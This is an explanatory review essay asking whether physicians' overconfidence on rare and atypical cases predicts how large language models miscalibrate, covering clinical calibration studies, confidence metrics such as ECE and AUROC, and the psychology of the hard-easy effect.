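# Whether physicians' overconfidence in rare cases predicts how AI models fail

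## What is compared and how confidence is scored

Diagnostic overconfidence means that a clinician's diagnoses are right less often than the clinician's confidence in them implies. Researchers usually study it by giving doctors written cases and asking for a diagnosis and a confidence rating. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same cases and rate their confidence too. Doctors' confidence falls much less than their accuracy when a case is difficult, so models might also be confident in wrong diagnoses of rare cases.

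It matters whether that expectation is sound, because confidence often decides which answers get a second look. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test or call a colleague. A hospital using a model might send low-confidence answers to a person and accept the rest without review. Neither safeguard catches a confident error on a rare case.

Physicians' doubt is already an imperfect safeguard against misdiagnosis. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, had 117 internal medicine residents diagnose eight written cases each, then asked whether they had wanted extra resources. The residents had wanted more resources for 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of the cases they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were less confident when wrong, by about 12 points out of 100, but this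 did little to make them want help on those cases.

### Four meanings of "rare case"

People use "rare case" for at least four different things, and the comparison between doctors and models goes wrong quickly if they run together.

One kind of rare case is a patient with a rare disease. *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap* (Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the European legal threshold of fewer than 5 patients per 10,000 people. The World Health Assembly's 2025 resolution, which the health information network HIFA reproduces in *Resolution on Rare Diseases officially adopted at the 78th World Health Assembly*, gives the same threshold as fewer than 1 in 2,000 and counts more than 7,000 such diseases. This definition covers only how many people have a disease, not how it presents. Cystic fibrosis is rare by the European standard, but a patient with it can have exactly the signs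 that a textbook lists.

An atypical presentation is close to the reverse: a disease, often a common one, that shows itself through unusual or misleading signs. A heart attack without chest pain is the standard example. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers and found that fewer than two thirds defined the term at all, and that the definitions disagreed even for the same disease. They propose sorting a patient's features into four kinds:

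- primary features, which textbooks always list (chest pain in a heart attack)
- suggestive features, which are not classical but bring the disease to mind (shock with fluid in the lungs)
- uncommon features, which belong to the disease but seldom appear (fatigue or dizziness in multiple sclerosis)
- chameleon features, which are classical signs of some other disease (sudden confusion in a stroke)

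The presentations that lead to errors lack the primary features and have some mix of the others. Harada and colleagues cite a figure of up to about 30% of patients in internal medicine departments, so these presentations are not especially rare.

A case that most clinicians get wrong can also be entirely routine, with no unusual disease or sign. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 primary care practitioners about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors whose screening mammogram comes back positive. The median estimate of her chance of having breast cancer was 50%. The evidence-based answer is 3% to 9%. Practitioners did even worse with a hypothetical disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Among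 1,000 people, that test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. These are estimates about a patient, not ratings of confidence in one's own diagnosis, so they do not measure overconfidence in the sense used below.

The last meaning, a fact that seldom appears in the text a model learned from, applies only to models. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimates how many documents in open training collections use a piece of hospital shorthand in its clinical sense, and compares those estimates with counts from real discharge notes. "AVSS", a routine entry meaning "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in the notes, but only about 12 documents use it that way in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). "GBM", for the brain cancer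 glioblastoma, is less common in the notes, with 1,824 occurrences, but far more common in Dolma, with about 204,000 documents.

Jia and colleagues found that the models they tested were more accurate on terms that appeared more often in the training text. OLMo Instruct 7B, a small model trained on Dolma, got 54% of their shorthand questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model with undisclosed training data, got 96%, so what counts as too rare to learn depends heavily on the model.

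Rare diseases tend to have thin literatures. Ardigò and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 publications for 72% of the 5,257 non-cancer diseases they analyzed. But the counts ranged from one to over 250,000, and prevalence predicts them poorly. *Which Neurodevelopmental Disorders Get Researched and Why?* reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between prevalence and publication count across 35 disorders. Publication count is also only a rough proxy for the amount of training text. A model's failure on a rare disease could therefore be due to the disease's low prevalence or to how little is written about it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on models' handling of rare diseases, held corpus frequency fixed to begin separating these causes. The gap between diseases stayed about as large, but there were too few matched pairs to rule out exposure to text as the explanation.

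### Scoring confidence

Suppose a doctor or a model answers N cases and attaches to each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration is the agreement between those numbers and reality. Of all the answers at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the usual formulas, which come to this in plain notation:

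accuracy = (number of correct answers) / N

mean confidence = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. The subtraction assumes that the ratings are probabilities, which is more likely to be true for some people than for others. Morgan and colleagues had the impression that practitioners often do not think in probabilities, and a doctor who circles 7 out of 10 may not mean "I am right seven times in ten".

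Overconfidence is an average over a whole set, so excess confidence at one level can cancel a shortage at another. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

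where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Dropping the sign has a price, because ECE alone cannot tell a reader whether a model is too sure or not sure enough. Two results from Michael and colleagues make the point. OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.15 on a set of law-school logic problems, where it was right 97% of the time and only 82% confident. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also had an ECE of 0.15, on true-or-false trivia, where it was 99% confident and right 85% of the time. Someone worried about unchecked errors would care about the trivia result and could more or less ignore the logic one.

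Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence rating would damage calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Discrimination is often more useful than calibration for deciding which answers a person should check.

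### How a pooled average loses the rare cases

A hypothetical system handles 1,000 cases, 900 common and 100 rare. It gives every common case 92% confidence and every rare case 85%.

| Cases | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 92% | 94% | −2 points |
| Rare | 100 | 85% | 40% | +45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 91.3% | 88.6% | +2.7 points |

The system is 45 points overconfident on rare cases, although its pooled gap of 2.7 points makes it look well calibrated. Rare cases are a tenth of the total but produce 60 of its 114 errors. If the hospital checks only the cases below 80% confidence, it checks none of the rare ones.

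The other measures are of limited help. With ten-point bins, the common and rare cases fall into different bins and the ECE is 6.3 points, which is higher but not alarming. With twenty-point bins, they share a bin and the ECE drops back to 2.7. The AUROC for the whole set is about 0.74, which seems respectable but comes entirely from the seven-point difference in confidence between the two groups. Among the rare cases alone, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and confidence can't help distinguish the 40 correct answers from the 60 wrong ones.

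In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. Confidence closely matched the share of correct answers over the whole set, but the match was worse for people with few Wikipedia pages linking to them. The differences by nationality were larger, with acceptable calibration for Americans and French people and very poor calibration for almost all Indian and Chinese people. This is called grouping loss, the error that remains when cases with different true chances of being right share one confidence score. It can persist even when calibration over the whole set is perfect, so a claim about rare cases needs figures for those cases.

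### Reading a model's confidence

A doctor's confidence score is whatever the doctor reports. A model's confidence can be scored in at least three ways, and the scores may differ.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to state a probability along with its answer, which is called verbalized confidence. This works with any system and most closely matches what researchers ask of physicians. However, the stated probabilities tend to be coarse. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the ratings from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models that reason at length before answering.

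Token probabilities come from inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. *EVADE* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, turns these into a single score by taking the geometric mean over the n tokens of the answer:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score about 0.71. The score measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to how likely the diagnosis is to be right. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), on medical questions about images, notes that token probabilities also become less reliable after training on human feedback, in which people's preferences shape a model's answers. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once its text contains "the answer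 should be C", the token C is nearly certain to follow, whether or not C is correct. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem. *EVADE* combines stated confidence with token probability because stated confidence in medical models can be too high to trust by itself.

The remaining approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of ten answers are appendicitis, confidence in appendicitis is 0.7. This method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it requires ten runs instead of one, and someone has to decide when two differently worded diagnoses are the same. It also assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a wrong diagnosis if the model repeats it every time.

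Which of these three families works best seems to depend on the cases. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods from the three families on open-ended diagnosis. Some of the methods that rely on stated confidence did better on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues, but clearly worse than the other families on cases adapted from medical licensing exams. A finding that a model is overconfident therefore applies only to the method used to measure its confidence, until someone repeats the finding with another method.

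A confidence score applies to one moment in the case. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented consultation in which a model is 98% sure of appendicitis after hearing of stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The patient then mentions watery diarrhea, and the model switches to a urinary tract infection at 95%. Most published tests would miss this change because they present the complete case at the start.

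### Three tests of the prediction

Inferring how models fail from how doctors fail involves three predictions: the direction of the error, where it occurs and how to correct it. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

Direction is the easiest test to pass. If the clinical pattern carries over, a model's overconfidence should grow as cases get rarer, in whichever of the four senses applies. If its confidence falls in step with its accuracy, the prediction fails. A pass would not show that overconfidence has the same cause in doctors and models, because any confidence signal that follows accuracy only loosely tends to produce the hard-easy effect, with more overconfidence on hard items than on easy ones.

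A match in location also requires doctors and models to be confidently wrong on the same cases. Doctors might be confidently wrong about heart attacks without chest pain, while a model is confidently wrong about a syndrome described in only six publications. Overconfidence would then rise with rarity in both, but a hospital that used the doctors' errors to decide where to check the model would check the wrong patients.

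The remedy test is whether the things that reduce overconfidence in doctors, such as listing alternative diagnoses before settling on one, also reduce it in models. The result depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose an intervention takes ten points off every confidence rating in the invented system above. Overconfidence on the rare cases falls from 45 points to 35, which could be reported as a success. But the common cases go from 2 points underconfident to 12, the ECE rises from 6.3 points to 14.3, and the AUROC stays at 0.74 because the order of the answers has not changed. To improve discrimination, a remedy has to lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

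## Physicians' confidence in difficult, rare and atypical cases

*Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests* (Meyer, Payne and Meeks, 2013) provides the clearest evidence that doctors stay confident on cases they get wrong. In the experiment, 118 general internists in the United States each worked through four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case had four phases: history, physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After every phase, the internists listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the definitive test, they also said what else they would want, such as another test, a referral, a colleague's opinion or reference material.

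The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If those ratings are read as percentages, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

The drop in confidence was statistically significant, but Meyer and colleagues thought it was probably too small to matter in practice. More confident internists asked for fewer additional tests, so overconfidence could lead them to miss an error. However, internists asked for reference material more often on the harder cases, so they had apparently noticed some of the difficulty even though their confidence fell only slightly.

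The figure for difficult diagnoses comes from only two cases. If every internist completed both, about 14 of 236 answers were correct, too few to tell whether the internists who got a hard case right were more confident than those who got it wrong.

A similar pattern appears in dentistry, with less extreme cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants judged seven cases. The share who answered correctly ranged from 35% on the hardest case to 70% on the easiest, and average confidence on those cases was 6.3 and 7.2 out of 10. Participants were least confident about a different case, which 54% got right.

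### Doubt about correct diagnoses

An earlier experiment on hard cases found more underconfidence than overconfidence. Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, tested senior medical students, residents and faculty internists at three academic medical centers. The written cases often left out the biopsy or scan that would have revealed the diagnosis, and the three groups together got only 40% right. The researchers inferred confidence by asking participants to rate, on a scale of 1 to 4, whether they would seek help with the case, and treated wanting help as a sign of doubt about the diagnosis.

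Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), a magazine account of the study, gives enough figures to work out roughly what happened in every hundred diagnoses:

| Per 100 diagnoses | Faculty | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and trusted | 27 | 22 |
| Right, but doubted | 23 | 22 |
| Wrong, and doubted | 37 | 41 |
| Wrong, but trusted | 13 | 15 |

Faculty were right about 68% of the time when they trusted a diagnosis and 38% of the time when they doubted it, so their doubt helped predict errors. They also doubted too often, questioning 60 of every 100 diagnoses when 50 were wrong. Only about a quarter of their wrong diagnoses were ones they had trusted.

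Measuring doctors' confidence by whether they seek help probably exaggerates their underconfidence. A doctor can correctly think that pneumonia is the most likely explanation and still want a colleague to look at the patient.

In Friedman's experiment, students' trust or doubt in their answers matched the outcome in 78% of cases, compared with 64% for faculty and 63% for residents. Friedman's explanation was that the students knew the cases were far beyond them. But a student who doubted every answer and got a quarter of them right would score 75% on this measure without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

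In *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Berner and Graber (2008) reviewed the literature and argued that physicians generally underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. According to HealthDay's news summary of the review, *Doctors overestimate ability to make right diagnosis*, they also argued that most errors happen when doctors don't feel unsure, because unsure doctors are more likely to seek specialist help.

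In Friedman's figures, doubt accompanied most of the wrong diagnoses, but the errors that survive into a patient's record could still be mostly confident ones if doubt leads doctors to take a second look and catch some of their mistakes. A review of known errors can't show how often confident doctors are wrong, because it leaves out the times they were confident and right. Berner and Graber made a reasonable case that overconfidence does harm, but they relied on other people's data and did not measure calibration themselves.

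Findings since then are still mixed. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung found 77 studies that recorded clinicians' confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 analyzed its calibration, and another 24 recorded both confidence and accuracy without analyzing calibration. Some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence, which Aiyer and colleagues associate with trainees. They conclude that overconfidence is most common on complex cases. However, they were mapping the field and did not grade the studies' quality.

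### Whether confidence separates right from wrong

The average gap between confidence and accuracy does not measure discrimination, and researchers disagree about which matters more in a clinic. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) describe the dispute in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*. Some researchers think the main danger is that doctors overrate themselves in general. Others, including Eva and Regehr, reply that doctors seldom need to know their overall success rate and mostly need discrimination, so that they can recognize the particular patient for whom they should slow down. Fraundorf and colleagues think both skills are probably valuable and that too few studies have compared them.

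*Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy et al., 2025) measured both accuracy and confidence, using 60 short cases of sudden headache. In the study, 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. After each decision, they marked their confidence on a line from a random guess, scored as 50%, to complete certainty, scored as 100%. Because guessing would get about half of these two-way decisions right, the confidence scores can be compared directly with accuracy, unlike ratings out of 10.

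The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average, so they were overconfident by about 9 points, far less than the 58 points on Meyer's harder cases. Still, 46 of the 52 physicians were more confident than accurate.

The physicians were also more confident when they were right, but typically by only about 4 points. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well a person's confidence separates their right and wrong answers, relative to how well it could given their skill at the task. A score of 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information, and these physicians scored about 0.6. When they wrongly sent an urgent case away, they were still 84% confident on average, slightly more than when they raised a false alarm.

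Confidence tracks accuracy better in some other groups of clinicians and worse in others. The internal medicine residents tested by Staal and colleagues were surer of their correct diagnoses than of their incorrect ones, with a standardized difference of 0.89, conventionally a large effect. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians solved 60 cases and failed to solve 51, with a median confidence of 8 out of 10 on both sets, so their confidence was almost no help in identifying which diagnoses needed checking. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes clinicians who were overconfident about statistical questions but still surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones. On some of those questions, the confidence of the better performers distinguished less well between right and wrong answers, because they were also very confident in their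 few mistakes.

*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* found that anesthesiology residents were, by contrast, clearly underconfident. They answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but expressed confidence in only 64.2% of their answers. Their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones well, since they were right 90.8% of the time when confident and 63.3% when not. Half of the residents still made at least one confident mistake. The questions tested knowledge of a procedure rather than diagnostic reasoning, so the results do not contradict those on hard cases, but they are evidence against treating overconfidence as a fixed trait of doctors.

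Experience doesn't consistently predict overconfidence either. Lakhlifi and colleagues found little variation with seniority or specialty, although they had few physicians in each group. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students were the most overconfident group. They were worse than residents and specialists at matching skin images to diagnoses, but their confidence wasn't comparably lower. Friedman's students, by contrast, seem to have recognized that they didn't know the diagnoses.

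### Atypical presentations

This evidence doesn't establish that doctors are worst calibrated on atypical presentations, because most of it concerns difficulty, and cases are difficult for many reasons. Of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 19 varied how complex or difficult the cases were. They did this, according to the review, by giving the patient several illnesses at once or including findings that point to different diagnoses. Neither method makes a disease rare or necessarily makes its presentation atypical.

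There is good evidence that atypical presentations lead to missed diagnoses. Harada and colleagues found an association between atypical presentations and diagnostic errors or delays in nearly every study they reviewed. One of the largest, by Canto in 2000, followed 434,877 American heart attack patients and found that those without chest pain were significantly less likely to be admitted with the right initial diagnosis. In Lever's 2013 study of strokes, 79% of the patients whose stroke was missed had nontraditional symptoms. Liang's smaller study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, found that misdiagnosed patients had less typical presentations than the others. In a 2025 experiment by Liberman, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed a stroke with mild symptoms, while none misdiagnosed a typical one.

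Harada and colleagues collected data on errors and delays, which don't measure how confident the doctors were. A doctor who misses a heart attack may have been sure it was indigestion, or may have been uneasy and sent the patient home anyway. Both count as errors, but only the first involves overconfidence.

Kafke, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2023), in *Can clinical decision support systems be an asset in medical education?*, varied how typical a case was and measured confidence, though with students. They gave 166 fourth- and fifth-year medical students in Berlin one of two cases, either tonsillitis with its textbook signs or a pulmonary embolism that presented as upper abdominal pain. The students worked on their case with textbooks and websites, and also with a symptom-checker app, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. When working without the app, they rated their trust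 in their own diagnoses from 0 to 100%.

Three specialists scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5, giving full marks when both the organ system and the disease mechanism were right. For tonsillitis, 81 of 83 students earned full marks, compared with one of 82 for the embolism. The published statistics imply that average confidence fell from about 72% for tonsillitis to about 50% for the embolism, the atypical case.

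Kafke and colleagues concluded that students underrate themselves on typical cases and are aware of their limits on atypical ones. The second half of that conclusion depends on partial credit. Twenty-nine students scored 4 out of 5 on the embolism for diagnoses that were close, and near misses like these raise the average score to near the students' level of confidence. If only full marks count as correct, the students were about 25 points underconfident on tonsillitis and nearly 50 points overconfident on the embolism. This is an unusually stark hard-easy effect, but the comparison does not isolate atypicality, because the two cases differed in disease as well as presentation. A fair test would show some doctors an embolism with its usual signs and others an embolism with abdominal pain.

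The headache experiment comes a little closer to testing practicing physicians on atypical cases. Half of its cases contained warning signs such as fever, a stiff neck or a sudden onset, any one of which should have made the case urgent. Median accuracy was 57.7% on cases with a single warning sign, compared with 87.5% on cases with two or more and 86.5% on cases with none. Confidence did not differ significantly among the three groups. An emergency with a single warning sign is less obvious but not misleading, so these cases resemble only the milder kinds of atypical presentation.

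Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay*, followed 755 patients admitted from a Swiss emergency room to internal medicine wards. The diagnosis at discharge differed substantially from the emergency room's in 12.3% of cases. Those patients stayed in hospital longer, and 8.6% of them died there, compared with 3.8% of the others, though Hautz and colleagues could not show that the wrong diagnosis caused either difference.

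The emergency physicians had rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and how typical the patient was of the diagnosis they had given. The odds that the diagnosis would later change were about three times as high when physicians rated the patient as atypical (odds ratio 3.04, 95% confidence interval 1.33 to 6.96). Diagnoses made with higher confidence changed slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. These estimates are uncertain because the questionnaires were missing for 250 patients, and one method of filling in the missing answers lowered the odds ratio for atypical patients to 2.21. Typicality ratings were also of little practical use as a warning, raising the AUROC for predicting a changed diagnosis from 0.52 to 0.58.

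Doctors rated how typical a patient was for the assigned diagnosis, so a patient could look atypical because that diagnosis was wrong. One patient in the study arrived from the emergency room with a diagnosis of constipation but turned out to have acute pancreatitis. Such a patient could have ordinary signs of pancreatitis and still look odd as a case of constipation. The atypical rating may therefore have been a form of doubt, which the doctors expressed more readily when asked about the patient than when asked about their own confidence. If so, doctors have some awareness of the cases that mislead them.

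There is even less evidence on rare diseases. None of these studies was designed to compare doctors' confidence in diagnosing a rare disease with their confidence in diagnosing a common one whose signs were equally clear.

### Written cases and real patients

Some of the measured overconfidence may come from how the studies ask about confidence. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that a rating such as "somewhat confident" cannot show overconfidence, because it doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Ratings out of 10, such as those in Meyer's experiment, have a milder version of this problem, since doctors may not mean them as probabilities.

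The result still holds when doctors give probabilities. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, physicians put the right diagnosis first in 32% of cases and somewhere in their top three in 42%. The rheumatologists among them gave themselves a 61% chance of being right when the correct diagnosis was in their top three and 55% when it was not. They were overconfident under either way of scoring, but the gap is ten points smaller if a correct second or third diagnosis counts. Aiyer and colleagues found 24 studies that let clinicians list several diagnoses, so this ambiguity affects a good part of the literature.

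The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. Researchers often look for cases that doctors find hard, which makes almost any doctor look overconfident. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 90% of ordinary patients correctly and reports 90% confidence. If a researcher tests the same doctor only on patients whom most doctors misdiagnose, the doctor will appear badly overconfident, even though that confidence is accurate in everyday practice. Lakhlifi and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work, and it is one reason they tried to write cases that resembled real practice.

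Physicians' high confidence can be largely justified with ordinary patients. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 real cases. Of the final diagnoses they had suspected from the start, the residents rated two thirds "practically certain", the highest possible rating, and they agreed with the senior physician in 51 of the 55 cases. Agreement with a senior colleague is weaker proof than a biopsy, since both physicians can make the same mistake. Still, the residents' confidence looks much more reasonable than that of the internists on Meyer's harder cases.

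Written cases also leave out the conditions in which doctors work. More than half of the studies in the review by Aiyer and colleagues used them. One of the other studies found that nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be wider or narrower at the bedside.

### How strong the evidence is

Four of these studies allow a direct comparison of the falls in accuracy and confidence. The figures are in points out of 100, so ratings out of 10 are multiplied by ten. For the students, only full marks count as correct.

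| Comparison | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harder and easier cases, internists (Meyer and colleagues) | 50 | 8 |
| Worst- and best-answered mouth lesions, dentists and students (*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*) | 35 | 9 |
| One warning sign and two or more, physicians (Lakhlifi and colleagues) | 30 | not significant |
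| Atypical embolism and typical tonsillitis, students (Kafke and colleagues) | 96 | 22 |

In every row, confidence fell at most about a quarter as much as accuracy. This held across different participants, diseases and scales, so the finding that confidence falls much less than accuracy on hard written cases is fairly secure. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the first, second and fourth rows each depend on only two to four cases, and the dentists' row compares the extremes of seven cases.

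There is moderately strong evidence that clinicians' confidence helps predict which of their answers are right, though often only slightly, and on the endocrinology cases it was close to useless. It is less certain whether doctors are overconfident across their everyday work, because the result depends on the mix of cases and on whether researchers ask doctors to rate their confidence or to say whether they want help.

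The evidence that atypical presentations in particular produce overconfidence is weak. It comes mainly from students diagnosing one case of embolism and from headache cases with a single warning sign, and both results could reflect difficulty alone. These studies do not estimate overconfidence for rare diseases with textbook presentations.

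## Why confidence falls less than accuracy as cases get harder

Doctors' tendency to stay confident on hard cases is an instance of the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, mostly with trivia questions. People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in detail in 1977. In their data, people shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence at the point where they got roughly 75% to 80% of two-choice questions right.

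That early work classed a question as hard if many participants got it wrong. This exaggerates the effect, because questions that people missed by chance count as hard and also raise their measured overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided the problem by setting difficulty in advance. They used 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, and rated a question harder the closer the two numbers were. Their 35 participants got 81.4% of the easier half right and 57.8% of the harder half.

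Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then measured how far confidence followed accuracy:

sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard questions) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard questions)

A sensitivity score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Untrained adults averaged 0.37. Eight people who worked on this subject, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, averaged 0.60, and nobody reached 1. People who had earlier trained with feedback on their calibration were better calibrated than the untrained adults over the whole test, but their sensitivity was only 0.30. Training had changed their overall confidence without making them better at noticing which questions were hard.

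### Deriving the effect

Suppose confidence c depends on accuracy p along a straight line with slope b, the same quantity as the sensitivity ratio:

c = a + b × p

overconfidence = c − p = a − (1 − b) × p

If b is below 1, overconfidence must rise as accuracy falls. It is zero where accuracy p = a / (1 − b) and becomes underconfidence on easier questions.

The untrained adults were right 68.4% of the time and 74.1% confident on average. With a slope of 0.37, the intercept *a* is about 0.49, and confidence equals accuracy at about 78%, which matches the estimate Lichtenstein and Fischhoff read from their graph. On this line, the same people would be 12 points overconfident on a test where they got 58% right and 8 points underconfident on one where they got 90% right.

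Random error alone can push the slope below 1. Suppose a doctor sees 100 easy cases, each with a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis, and 100 hard cases, each with a 50% chance. The doctor can tell easy cases from hard ones, but a fifth of the time mistakenly gives an easy case a rating of 50% or a hard case a rating of 90%. The average rating is then 82% for easy cases and 58% for hard ones, which gives a slope of 0.6. The doctor is 8 points underconfident on easy cases and 8 points overconfident on hard ones, even though average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%.

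Sorting the same 200 cases by rating gives a different impression. The cases rated 90% include 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones, so the doctor gets only 82% of them right and seems overconfident about the same kind of case that looked underrated before. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this to reconcile two literatures that seemed to contradict each other. Researchers who averaged people's stated probabilities at each true probability had generally found underconfidence, while those who counted correct answers at each stated probability had found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments before they report them.

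### How much of it is an artifact

If random error can produce the effect, some of the measured effect may not reflect any bias in how people think. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) used two-choice trivia studies to try to estimate how much comes from random error.

Part of the effect comes from the ends of the rating scale. On a two-choice question, where ratings run from 50% to 100%, someone who should report 50% can only err upward, and someone who should report 100% can only err downward. Another part comes from using the same accuracy score to measure both how hard a test was and how overconfident people were on it. Someone who guesses unluckily will then seem to have taken a hard test and been overconfident on it.

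Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 of their own data sets. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. Correcting for the scale ends alone reduced this rise to 4.1 points. To avoid using accuracy twice, they measured difficulty on one part of the questions and overconfidence on the other, which alone reduced the rise to 4.2 points. With both corrections, it was 2 points and no longer statistically significant, although they warned that errors could accumulate when the corrections are combined.

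The way researchers choose questions may also affect how overconfident people appear. Trivia writers like surprising facts, such as that Rome is farther north than New York. Anyone who reasons from the two cities' winters will be confidently wrong, but that reasoning works for most pairs of cities, so their confidence may be about right for cities in general.

Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had selected with 35 sets drawn at random from a natural category, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones. People were therefore overconfident by 9 points on the selected sets and 1 point on the random ones.

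Critics of earlier comparisons between selected and random question sets had objected that the random sets were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared hard selected and random sets matched at about 65% accuracy, and overconfidence was still 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones. Selection seems to matter beyond its effect on difficulty, but it doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) likewise cite evidence that overconfidence persists when researchers don't select the questions.

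These criticisms don't apply equally to doctors. Lucky and unlucky guesses can't explain much in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, because accuracy dropped so much. The ends of the scale matter more there, since nearly any error in a confidence rating from 0 to 10 has to be upward when doctors are right only 6% of the time. Selection matters too, because a case that 94% of internists miss is likely to contain misleading cues, like the question about Rome and New York.

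### Explanations with a real cause

Other researchers think people really are overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people settle on an answer and then search their memory mostly for reasons that support it. They also noted earlier evidence that people's confidence ratings were not just careless, because people were willing to bet money on answers they called certain, about 20% of which were wrong.

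Another explanation is that people overlook what they don't know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) asked participants to list their thoughts as they answered trivia questions. Those who thought more about missing information were less overconfident. This account fits rare diseases well, because a doctor who has never heard of a disease can't consider it, and the list of diagnoses that do come to mind may seem more complete than it is.

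Motivation is a weaker explanation. A wish to think well of themselves should make people overrate themselves in every comparison. But Moore and Healy, in *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), report that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own scores and yet believe they did worse than others. Poor information can produce that combination more readily than vanity can. A student who expected to get 7 out of 10 but got 3 might guess 5 after a test that felt hard, and guess 6 for everyone else, having even less evidence about how they did.

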